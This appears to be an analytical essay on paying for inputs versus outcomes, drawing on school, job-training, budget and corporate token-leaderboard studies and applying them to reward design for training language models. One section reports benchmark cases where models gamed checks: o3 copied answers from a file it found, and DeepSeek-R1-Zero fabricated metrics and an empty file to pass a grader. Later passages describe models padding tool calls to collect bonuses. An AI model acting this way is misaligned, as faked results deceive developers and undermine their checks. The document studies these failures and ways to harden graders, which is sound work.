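| Dallas, grade 2 | $2 per book | $13.81 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| New York, grade 4 | up to $25 per test | $139.43 | −0.026 | 0.062 |
| New York, grade 7 | up to $50 per test | $231.55 | 0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, grade 9 | $20 to $50 per grade of C or better | $695.61 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

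The effects are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An effect of 0.17 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. None of the effects in the table is distinguishable from zero, but the experiments were too small to detect effects much below 0.15.

The case for paying for inputs comes from one group in Dallas. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173, while those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.118 lower than their control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fryer suspects that reading English books got in the way of the weaker Spanish readers' lessons, but has no direct test of this. Because the gain disappears in the average, it is weak support for a general rule. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer 2010), the working paper, concluded that rewards for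 inputs raise achievement and rewards for outputs don't, but the published version offers this only as speculation.

Interviews in New York suggest that paying for scores did little because pupils didn't know how to raise them. Researchers followed twelve pupils and asked them after each test how they could earn more on the next one. The pupils were keen on the money, but they talked about reading the questions more carefully or not racing to finish. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. Pupils in Dallas were paid for reading books, so they only had to know how to read one.

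A model in training has the same difficulty with a question it never answers correctly, because it learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt gets the same reward. But if a few attempts succeed, training reinforces whatever they did, and the model doesn't have to know in advance what works.

Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, found larger gains in Washington, DC. Seventeen schools paid pupils in grades six to eight for attendance, good behaviour, results on short tests and two things that each school chose, such as homework or wearing the uniform. Pupils received about $550 each in the first year. They committed 28 percent fewer behavioural offences than pupils in the control schools, and their scores rose by 0.15 in reading and 0.14 in maths for each year of payments. The first-year results remained statistically significant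 under a stricter calculation that accounted for assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils. The second-year and combined results fell just short of significance. Because the schools paid partly for test results, this was also not a pure test of paying for inputs.

The most direct comparison comes from maternity care in India, where Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, offered to pay some providers for the care they gave and others for their patients' health. The economists call the second kind payment for outputs, but a mother's health is an outcome in the sense used here. Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding after birth by similar amounts, but the health-based payments were four times as large. That ratio depends partly on the rates in the contracts and excludes the cost of checking what providers did. Still, a health service that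 knew which practices prevent bleeding and could verify them cheaply would have little reason to choose the more expensive contract.

Providers with different qualifications did equally well when they were paid for the care they gave, but those with advanced qualifications may have done better than the rest when they were paid for health outcomes. One would expect this if skilled people make better use of the freedom to choose their own methods.

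None of these schemes paid for resource use alone. In Dallas a pupil earned the $2 only by scoring at least 80 percent on a quiz about the book, with one attempt allowed, so time spent reading earned nothing by itself. In India the experimenters verified the care. The evidence therefore supports rewarding verified good practice, which is much narrower than rewarding hours, tokens or searches. A developer who rewards a model for individual steps in its work is likewise assuming that those steps help.

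### Effort moves to whatever is measured

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A strong reward for a measured task encourages work on it but draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the principal may do better with a weak reward for the measured task or a flat salary.

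Suppose a trainer has 40 hours a week to divide between interview practice, which gets people into jobs quickly, and teaching a trade, which helps them keep those jobs. The value to the city is √a + √b, where a and b are the hours spent on each, so the first hours of either are worth the most. A trainer on a salary divides the time evenly, for a value of about 8.9. If the city then pays a bonus for quick placements, the trainer spends all 40 hours on interview practice and the value falls to about 6.3. The bonus would make up the loss only if it led the trainer to work 80 hours a week.

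The flat salary works here because most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and will divide their effort sensibly between tasks if no incentive favors one of them. A developer can't count on a model to do this, so they usually have to measure the neglected task as well.

Alongside the Washington experiment, Fryer and colleagues report one in Houston that shows the same shift in real schools. Twenty-five schools paid ten- and eleven-year-olds $2 for each maths skill they mastered on a computer program. Parents also got $2, and teachers could earn bonuses for test results. The pupils mastered 1.09 standard deviations more skills than those in the control schools, but their scores on the state maths test rose by only 0.076 standard deviations. Their science and social studies scores fell.

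The effects behind these averages differed between stronger and weaker pupils. Those who had been good at maths beforehand gained 0.18 in maths and lost nothing in reading. Weaker pupils also mastered more skills, by about 0.7, but this large rise in output didn't improve their maths scores, and their results in other subjects fell by 0.11. Two years after the payments ended, they were still 0.13 behind in reading, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. A principal who pays for one task should therefore keep measuring the tasks it doesn't pay for, and should look at the results for weaker and stronger agents separately.

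### Clients who would have succeeded anyway

Agents can also game payment for outcomes when they can choose whom to help. Suppose one applicant for training has an 80 percent chance of finding work without it and 85 percent with it, while another has 20 percent without it and 50 percent with it. Training adds 5 percentage points for the first and 30 for the second. A centre paid for each placement will still prefer the first applicant, who is more likely to find work. Critics of job training call this cream skimming.

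JTPA paid for the level of participants' employment and wages, not the gain, and some staff responded as the critics feared. The book *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes a centre in Illinois where staff picked the applicants most likely to find work. A study of Tennessee estimated that the placement rate there would have been 61.6 percent, instead of 70.7, if eligible people had entered the programme at random. But a study of a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, found that caseworkers favoured applicants with poor prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest.

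The selection also reduced the programme's total benefit less than the example suggests. Heckman and colleagues estimated that women gained about the same from training over most of the range of earnings, and that only the lowest fifth gained nothing. The estimate assumes that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, but results for groups with different education and work histories also showed few clear differences. If gains are roughly equal, a centre that picks easy clients produces about as much benefit as one that doesn't. The main objection to cream skimming is then that it is unfair to the people it leaves out, some of whom had never heard of the programme.

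Centres had no such excuse for other tricks. Heckman and colleagues list centres that enrolled people only after they had found a job, kept unsuccessful trainees in "dead-end job clubs", or chose the accounting date on which a failure would hurt their figures least. Barnow and Smith (2004) surveyed the research in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and found that performance management systems had mostly not increased the average benefit of training but had encouraged selection and strategic behaviour.

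The obvious fix is to pay for the change in each trainee's earnings. The programme that followed JTPA tried a measure of this kind and dropped it. Measuring the change is also flawed, because people tend to sign up for training soon after losing a job, when their earnings would have recovered anyway. Comparing trainees with similar people outside the programme avoids this problem, but it costs more and brings back the delay.

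### Code written and software used

Software companies can count a developer's work at many points between the first line of code and a product that people use. A developer saves related changes as a commit and asks colleagues to review them in a pull request, and the team later packages the software as a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured how AI coding tools affected each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

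| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations of tools (1.0 = no change) | Units per release (1.0 = no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The last column divides each figure by the one for releases, which gives an idea of how spending per release would change at a company that paid a fixed amount per unit. The company would spend about 13 times as much per release as before if it paid by the line, and a little over twice as much if it paid by the commit. This would happen even if nobody cheated, because lines of code became easier to produce and no longer rose in proportion to finished software.

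Demirer and colleagues say the gap exists because people still have to review the code and prepare the releases, and AI-written code can't easily replace their time. They also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

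The study did not test any payment scheme, leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and has only indirect evidence on quality. But it gives principals a good reason to recheck a measure whenever the agent's tools change, and to choose measures as close to actual use as they can.

### Agents that cheat on the final check

A developer might instead reward only finished work that passes a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows that agents also find ways around such tests. Thaman gave 13 language models tasks such as analysing logs, rebuilding damaged data and speeding up programs, on computers where shortcuts were also available. A grader that the models could not access recomputed the correct result, and a log recorded every command. Thaman counted an exploit when a model, for example, tampered with a test, faked a required step or copied from files meant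 for the grader.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It came across a file that already listed the answers and copied them in two calls. The answers were right, so a reward for correct results would have given it full marks. A penalty of 0.05 per tool call would have made the problem worse, because the shortcut would have scored 0.30 more than the honest method.

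In another job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, which tested only for three numbers and a file with the right name. It then made up the numbers and saved an empty file. This passed the check.

Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew longer when developers rewarded it for correct answers. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had a 0.6 percent rate. All later training differed between the two DeepSeek models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it is consistent with the worry that rewarding only results also rewards shortcuts. On harder versions of the jobs, the rate rose for every model, reaching 1.8 and 1.2 percent for the two Claude models. All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025,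 so these rates are a poor guide to how often newer models cheat.

Better checks removed most of the exploits. Thaman took the grader's files out of the models' reach, protected the scoring code, tightened the rules on format and verified individual steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Part of the improvement was automatic because the models could no longer open the grader's files to copy from them, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler exploits. A developer whose agent cheats on an outcome check should still try to repair the check before replacing it with a count of searches or tokens. The training centres that chose their own enrolment and exit dates had access to the records that decided their budgets, much as the models had access to the grader's files.

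### Which measure suits which conditions

The first row in the table that fits is usually the best choice. The last row applies the lesson of cost-plus contracts to principals who can see only how much the agent used.

| Conditions | What to pay for | Precaution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is quick to check, and the agent largely controls it | The outcome | Keep the check and its records out of the agent's reach | A maths answer that a separate program verifies |
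| The outcome is quick to check, but luck or the choice of clients affects it | The outcome, adjusted for conditions or compared with a similar group | Limit the agent's power to choose clients and dates | Job placements, adjusted for local unemployment |
| The outcome comes late, but an early measure predicts the gain | The early measure | Test it again after payments start and when the agent's tools change | Training for a single occupation |
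| The outcome comes late or depends on others, but the principal can inspect the output | The output, at a set standard of quality | Check from time to time that the output still leads to the outcome | A government department's inspections |
| The principal knows which practices work and can verify them | The verified practice | Pay only for practice that passes a check | Books read, with a quiz; good maternity care |
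| Several tasks matter, and the principal can measure only some | A flat salary or a weak reward for people; for a model, a reward that also covers the neglected tasks | Keep tracking the tasks that earn nothing | Maths payments in Houston |
| The principal can count only hours, tokens or calls | Costs at most, with no margin on top | Look for a way to verify the work | Research that nobody can specify in advance |

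## Setting budgets and usage figures that do not become targets

A principal who pays for hours, tokens or calls usually sets a limit on them, which may give the agent a reason to use the full amount. Any unused budget may be lost at the end of the period, and whoever sets the next budget may conclude from low usage that the agent needs less.

Suppose a government office has $100,000 left in the last week of the year, and the best thing it can still buy with the money is worth only $40,000. If unspent money expires, the office loses nothing by making the purchase, so it goes ahead, but it has no reason to buy something worthless. If next year's budget is set to match this year's spending, returning the $100,000 also cuts next year's budget by $100,000, so the office has a reason to spend the money even on something worthless.

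Input-based budgeting, also called line-item budgeting, makes both problems more likely. It gives an organization separate sums for the things it uses, such as salaries, travel and equipment, rather than for what it delivers. Reviewers can easily see whether an office spent its travel money, but not what the trips achieved, and last year's figure is the easiest starting point for next year's. New Zealand abandoned this kind of budgeting in 1989.

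### Saving early and rushing late

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) uses a simple model to show that an agency can waste money at the end of the year even if its past spending doesn't affect its future budgets. In the model, the agency's money expires at the end of the year. The agency doesn't know how useful money will be in later months, and within any one period each extra dollar does less good than the one before. It therefore holds some money back in case something urgent comes up, and if nothing does, it spends the reserve before the money expires.

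To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose an agency has a budget of $2 million for the year. Spending $x million in half a year is worth $2a√x million, where a is 1.5 in a busy half and 0.5 in a quiet one. Each half is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the agency learns which only when that half begins.

| First half | Spent in first half | Spent in second half | Value of the last dollar if the second half is quiet | Value of the last dollar if it is busy |
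|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $0.40m | $1.60m | $0.40 | $1.19 |
| Busy | $1.38m | $0.62m | $0.64 | $1.91 |

In a year with two quiet halves, the agency spends $1.6 million in the second half, when it should have stopped at $250,000. The other $1.35 million buys things worth about $765,000, and the last dollar buys something worth 40 cents. This waste comes from the deadline. Cutting the budget would not solve it, because the last dollar is worth $1.03 on average across the four cases, so the total is about right.

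### The last week of the American fiscal year

Liebman and Mahoney tested the model on nearly all US federal contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, about 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the year's money in the last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

The surge was largest for purchases that can wait. Agencies did 28.6 percent of their spending on new buildings in the last week. For fuel, the share was only 0.7 percent, because the law generally forbids agencies to buy next year's supplies with this year's money. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the economists that every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, someone called to ask whether the office could use some money in the three hours it had left.

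A year-end surge in spending is not necessarily waste, since an agency can plan good projects in advance and start them if money remains. Liebman and Mahoney checked quality using government ratings of 686 large information technology (IT) projects worth $130 billion. The ratings combine cost, punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score, with each project weighted by its cost. The figure depends on which other differences between projects the analysis takes into account.

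The gap between last-week projects and others is much wider when projects are weighted by money. Projects in the bottom two of five rating bands took 48.7 percent of the money committed in the last week of the year and 8.6 percent of the money committed earlier. By number, they made up only 10.6 and 5.7 percent of projects, so a few very large, badly rated projects account for much of the gap in money. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published version, reports that the odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects. It also gives 25.79 and 3.04 percent as the shares of projects in the lowest band, but these are shares of money.

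The difference came from the information officers' judgements. Ratings for cost and punctuality were not measurably worse, though they are less informative because agencies can reset a project's targets after missing them. Liebman and Mahoney checked whether the officers marked projects down because they remembered the rush, but officers who had arrived within the past three years gave similar ratings. They also checked whether the drop arose because careless purchasing offices buy late, and found a similar drop among projects from the same office. They could not tell whether agencies were buying things they needed less or managing too many contracts at once. Haste probably played a part, since competitive contracts that drew only one bid were nearly 10 percent more common in the last week.

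### Letting agencies keep what they do not spend

If agencies rush to spend money because it will expire, those that can keep it should not rush. In 1992 the Department of Justice got permission to move unspent money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and similar projects. It can use the money for up to five years.

| Share of annual spending in the last week | IT | Everything else |
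|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department rushed its other purchases as much as other departments did, but it did not rush its IT purchases. Relative to the pattern elsewhere, the share of its IT spending that fell in the last week was 9.5 percentage points lower. This is good evidence about the timing of spending, but the evidence on quality is very limited. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and although it had the department's highest score, a single project can't show that carrying money over improves quality.

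To estimate the gain from a general rule, Liebman and Mahoney fitted their model to the surge and the drop in ratings, then simulated a government that lets agencies keep all unspent money. In the simulation, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13 percent and still get the same value from it. Letting agencies keep the money for just two extra months gives 66 percent of the full gain, and four months gives 90 percent. Letting them keep only half of their savings works less well, because an office that keeps 50 cents of each unspent dollar would still rather spend the dollar on something worth 60 cents.

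The plan works only if Congress leaves the savings alone. In the model, an agency that expects Congress to deduct them from its next budget saves nothing. This worry is realistic, since in 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Department of Justice for carrying money over instead of returning it to taxpayers. Liebman and Mahoney suggest leaving the carried-over sums out of the standard budget tables. Congress would then find it harder to take the money, but also harder to supervise the agency.

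They also acknowledge that Congress would lose some control over agencies, and that a deadline can push through useful projects that would otherwise stall. Savings must also stay with the office that made them, or each office will still spend everything. Chicago Booth Review (2013) reports that the economists consider the risks worth taking, but in their paper they leave a full assessment of the reform to others. The 13 percent figure is also based on the assumption that an agency and Congress value the same things. An agency that likes spending for its own sake would carry over money it ought to give back.

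### Companies that ranked staff by tokens

A usage figure can become a target even when no money is about to expire. In early 2026, several large technology companies tracked how many tokens each employee's AI tools used, and some displayed the totals as a ranking. People soon began to call using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

The best-known ranking was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 colleagues. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, citing The Information). Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user consumed about 281 billion tokens, which would cost $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The actual cost is not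 publicly known, because large customers usually get discounts.

The leaderboard offered only status, but Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company counted AI use in performance reviews, so employees had some reason to think a high total would help them. The leaderboard closed two days after The Information's story. Meta told Fortune that the leaderboard's creator had decided to take it down, and a notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason.

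The Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. Amazon had told staff that the totals would not affect their reviews, but Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) reports that several told the newspaper they thought managers were watching anyway. Amazon later switched the ranking off. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson called it an unapproved project created by employees and said Amazon monitors tokens to understand costs and does not require teams to use AI. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' report of a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI every week.

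Amazon's replacement measure is "normalised deployments", which heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes as showing how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. It tracks finished software more closely than a token count does, although AI tools can increase the amount of code much faster than the number of releases.

### Anonymous accounts of padding

The most detailed descriptions of padding come from unnamed employees. Gergely, the software engineer who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, interviewed several for *The Pulse*. One at Microsoft described asking an AI tool questions that the company's documentation already answered, and having it build features only to throw them away. This engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and was trying to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI rather than to top the ranking.

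An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely about one program that displayed a minimum expected spend, about $170 a month across two coding tools, and another that showed what every colleague spent. Some developers looked up their colleagues' totals and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average rises each month even if nobody needs more tokens.

404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* adds admissions from Amazon staff, including one who began cheating after managers complained that the employee used AI too little. These accounts agree with one another and describe what we would expect when companies reward use. But reporters looking for padding will tend to find people who pad, and none of the companies has published how much of its total usage was padding. A long-serving Meta engineer suggested to Gergely that the real purpose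 of Meta's leaderboard was to generate examples for training the company's own models, but this is a guess.

### The case for rewarding use

Defenders of usage figures argue that people need a push to learn a new tool. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people won't try something new without an incentive, but he also thought Amazon's ranking sounded unhealthy. Both views can be right, because people learn what a tool can do mostly from their first few uses, while a ranking by tokens rewards the ten-thousandth use just as much as the first. A target such as using AI once a week encourages that early learning without rewarding extra use.

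Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, went further, saying that the company's best engineer spent as much on tokens as they earned and was five to ten times more productive as a result. This may be true, but it is a single example that Bosworth chose, and an engineer who was already the best would probably use extra tokens better than most.

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers a yearly token budget worth about half their pay. Days later he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens, which turned the allowance into a minimum. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so Huang has an interest in high usage.

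The defenders' best evidence comes from Shopify, which built a token leaderboard in 2025, when AI tools were weaker and many developers had not tried them. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar asks heavy users what they are building, so anyone who inflates their usage may have to explain it to him. Shopify also cuts off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day, and restores it if they confirm the jump was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and revealed faults in the company's own systems. The account comes from the manager responsible, but it suggests that a company can display usage without rewarding it.

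### From leaderboards to caps

By June 2026 the same industry was trying to reduce its token use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among the companies imposing limits. Uber had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months. A spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that employees could now spend at most $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026).

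Uber's overrun does not prove that its staff wasted money. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the company must have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could tell how popular coding agents would become. A budget based on past spending is too low when a tool suddenly becomes more useful, and too high when an office has padded its past spending.

Microsoft followed in the summer, giving every division a token budget from July and making a cheaper model the company's default. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) describes an internal email, obtained by 404 Media, in which executive vice president Jay Parikh wrote that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". A few heavy users may account for much of the cost. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026)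 reports on a spreadsheet where about 350 employees entered their own spending. One had spent $28,000 in 28 days, while the median was roughly $300, though people who volunteer such figures may not be typical.

Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind its competitors. This is a good reason to set spending limits high, or to let people exceed them when they can explain why, but it doesn't justify rewarding people for reaching them.

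Caps can also recreate the problems of government budgets. Uber's limit works like a line-item budget, because money an employee saves on one tool does not raise the limit on another. If an unused allowance expires each month, the employee has the same reason as a federal agency to use it up. If managers base next year's caps on this year's totals, each team has a reason to keep its total high.

### Rules for a token budget

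Employees should not get a badge or a better review for using their whole allowance, or a warning for using little of it. This rules out Salesforce's minimum and Huang's $250,000 figure. For a model in training, the reward should not rise as the model approaches its limit. Shopify's check on sudden spending is a better use of a limit, because it makes a person look at the work before more money is spent.

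Managers should not cut a team's next budget because the team had money left over, though they can still cut it because the work has changed. Letting teams carry an unused allowance forward for a few months would remove most of the reason to rush to spend it.

A developer can inflate a software agent's limit without meaning to. Suppose the agent is not penalized for searching, so it always uses its full limit, and every three months the developer sets the new limit 20 percent above average use. A limit of 100 searches grows to 207 in a year, even though the questions are no harder. The developer should instead run some of the tasks with a lower limit and see whether the results get worse.

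Usage should appear in the accounts as a cost, beside the results it paid for. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) draws on a leaked memo to describe an approach at Accenture that goes some way towards this. The company pays $29 a month per person for Anthropic's Claude from a central fund and charges anything above that to a project, where a manager can compare the cost with the work. Accenture denies that the $29 is a firm limit. In training, a developer can do something similar by subtracting an amount from the reward for each unit of a resource the model uses.

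The comparison should not be a simple ratio, because a ratio can favour doing too little. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, recommends seeking the best "customer outcome per dollar", which could have this effect if taken literally. In the example of the sixteen searches, stopping after one search gives an average of ten right answers per unit of cost and stopping after four gives fewer than five, yet the principal does best with four. A manager who ranks teams by results per dollar would therefore reward the team that stops after one search.

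## Rewarding tool use without paying for needless calls

Developers sometimes reward tool use for the same reason companies encourage staff to try AI. A model that never searches cannot learn to search well. If no attempt in a GRPO group includes a search, comparing the attempts can't show whether searching helps. The usual remedy is a bonus for tool calls, but the bonus can easily keep rewarding calls after they stop helping.

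### Why developers add a bonus

*DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes a trial that shows both the need for a tool-use bonus and its danger. The developers trained a model to answer questions about images, which it could examine by writing Python code. At first it occasionally wrote code, which often failed to run. As training continued, it stopped writing code and gave short, direct answers. The developers then added a bonus for producing code. The model soon wrote code that ran, but later it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually padding that contained only placeholder comments.

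A bonus for calling a tool can help early in training and do harm later. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly without a tool. It handles the tool badly at first, so using it lowers the success rate to 45 percent, but with practice the rate would reach 70 percent. A reward of 1 for right answers alone pushes the model away from the tool before it gets that practice. Adding a bonus of 0.06 for any attempt with a call raises the expected reward for using the tool to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without it. After the practice, the tool raises the expected reward by 0.20 even without the bonus. The bonus then matters mainly on questions where the tool doesn't help, because it adds 0.06 to the reward for a needless call.

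A developer can also discourage tool use by accident. An early reward in *S1-VL* (2026) gave full tool-use marks to attempts that made no calls, and the model learned never to call a tool. The revised reward gave no marks for zero calls, full marks for one call and fewer marks with each further call, plus a bonus for making at least one. The model began using tools again, but the new reward favors making one call on every question, including those the model could answer without one.

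### One search agent trained with different rewards

*ProMMSearchAgent* contains an unusually direct comparison of ways to reward searching. The agent answers factual questions about pictures and can search the web by text or by image. The developers trained several versions from the same starting model on the same 6,549 questions, and changed only the reward:

- **Outcome only:** 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format.
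- **Any call:** 0.7 for a right answer, 0.2 for making at least one call and 0.1 for format.
- **Penalty for any call:** the same as outcome only, except that a right answer earns a tenth less if the agent made any call.
- **Needed searches:** 0.7 for a right answer, 0.2 for searching only when the model lacks the knowledge and 0.1 for format.

To decide which questions needed a search, the developers let the untrained model try each one eight times without tools. They labelled a question as needing a search only if all eight tries failed, which left 34 percent of the questions labelled as not needing one. The agent received the 0.2 reward when its decision to search or not matched the label. Another version raised this reward to 0.3 and lowered the reward for right answers to 0.6.

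The table gives each version's accuracy, with its tool ratio in brackets, both in percent. The last column is the simple average of the five accuracies.

| Reward | FVQA-test | InfoSeek | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | MMSearch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 (84.4) | 28.3 (86.1) | 35.8 (80.5) | 10.7 (71.4) | 21.1 (86.2) | 26.0 |
| Outcome only | 61.6 (99.9) | 52.1 (100) | 58.5 (99.0) | 32.3 (100) | 58.5 (100) | 52.6 |
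| Any call | 58.8 (99.8) | 50.3 (100) | 56.7 (98.0) | 31.2 (100) | 46.8 (100) | 48.8 |
| Penalty for any call | 56.9 (83.4) | 49.7 (83.2) | 54.7 (63.4) | 29.1 (88.4) | 48.2 (91.2) | 47.7 |
| Needed searches, 0.2 | 62.4 (88.1) | 55.3 (90.3) | 58.6 (74.7) | 32.5 (94.0) | 55.2 (96.7) | 52.8 |
| Needed searches, 0.3 | 57.6 (88.2) | 51.3 (94.8) | 55.1 (71.4) | 30.3 (95.0) | 53.0 (96.3) | 49.5 |

The tool ratio is the share of questions on which the agent made at least one call. An agent could make up to nine calls per question, so a ratio of 100 percent could mean one search per question or nine. The comparison therefore shows which rewards led the agent to skip searching altogether, but not which led it to search repeatedly.

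The agent rewarded for needed searches was hardly more accurate than the one rewarded only for right answers, with averages 0.2 points apart. The agent rewarded only for right answers did best on MMSearch, but its 3.3-point lead amounts to about six of 171 questions and could easily be chance. The agent rewarded for needed searches led by 3.2 points on 2,000 InfoSeek questions, which is on the edge of what chance would produce. The better argument for rewarding needed searches is that the agent answered a quarter of the SimpleVQA questions without searching and lost no accuracy.

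Rewarding any call produced the same near-constant searching as outcome-only training, with lower accuracy on every test. The paper's explanation, reward hacking, can't fully account for the lower accuracy. The bonus is the same for one call as for nine, so once every attempt in a GRPO group contains a call, it cancels out, and the two rewards train the model in almost the same way. The loss of accuracy must therefore have happened earlier in training, or the two runs differed partly by chance. Each row gives a single result, and a small change in weights, from 0.2 to 0.3 for the decision to search, lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points on every test. Gaps of that size are therefore weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

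The penalty reduced both searching and accuracy. *ProMMSearchAgent* describes it as a contradiction because it punishes the agent for a search that the question required. But when the agent can't answer without searching, a successful search still earns 0.91, while not searching earns only the 0.10 for format. The penalty causes harm on questions where the agent sometimes guesses right. If searching raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, the expected reward for the answer falls from 0.450 to 0.446, so the agent earns more by guessing. Other designs scale the penalty to the difficulty of the question.

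The labels have their own weaknesses. A question that the model answers correctly only once in eight tries is labelled "no search needed", although a search would probably help a great deal. The reward then discourages searching unless it raises the chance of success by at least 29 percentage points (0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29). When the developers checked 200 of the questions labelled as needing a search, 78.5 percent actually required outside knowledge. The labels also reflect the model's abilities before training, which change as it learns.

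Still, this design suited the agent's training. To save money, the developers had the agent search a local copy of Wikipedia, which lacked the answers to many of the questions. If they had rewarded only correct answers, the agent would have earned nothing for a sensible search when the answer was missing from the local copy.

### Recall, precision and unnecessary calls

A reward can count needless calls directly if the developer knows which calls a question requires. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions by chaining tools, for example looking up a compound's identifier and then using it to find the molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of two to six calls, 3.15 on average.

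Two standard measures compare an agent's calls with such a list. Recall is the share of the listed calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. If a question needs three calls, an agent that makes 18 calls, including those three, has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 17 percent. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. This agent's F1 is 0.29, while an agent that made only the three necessary calls would score 1.

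Dariani and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, using a model that had not been trained on examples so that only the reward would shape its behaviour. They then compared the result with a version rewarded for F1. Both rewards counted a call only if the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right arguments (inputs). The precision and recall in the table measure only the choice of tool.

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls repeating a tool already used | Precision | Recall | Attempts that never gave an answer |
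|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 19.7% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 94.3% | 90.0% | 0% |

An extra call could raise the recall reward but never lower it. The final answer did not affect the reward, so finishing earned nothing and ended the chance of another match. In 97 percent of attempts, the agent used up its allowance without answering. With two other versions of F1, one based only on tool names and one that also included a score for the answer, calls fell to 3.13 and 3.16 per question. The precision term was enough to stop the excess calls, but the agent also missed more of the necessary ones.

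F1 penalizes guessing more as the agent gets closer to a complete solution. If the agent has made n calls, m of them on the list of k correct calls, then F1 equals 2m ÷ (n + k). Another call raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being on the list exceeds m ÷ (n + k), which is half the current F1. If the agent has found nothing yet, a doubtful call can't lower its F1. If it has already made all the correct calls and no others, another call would need a better than even chance of being correct, and no correct calls are left.

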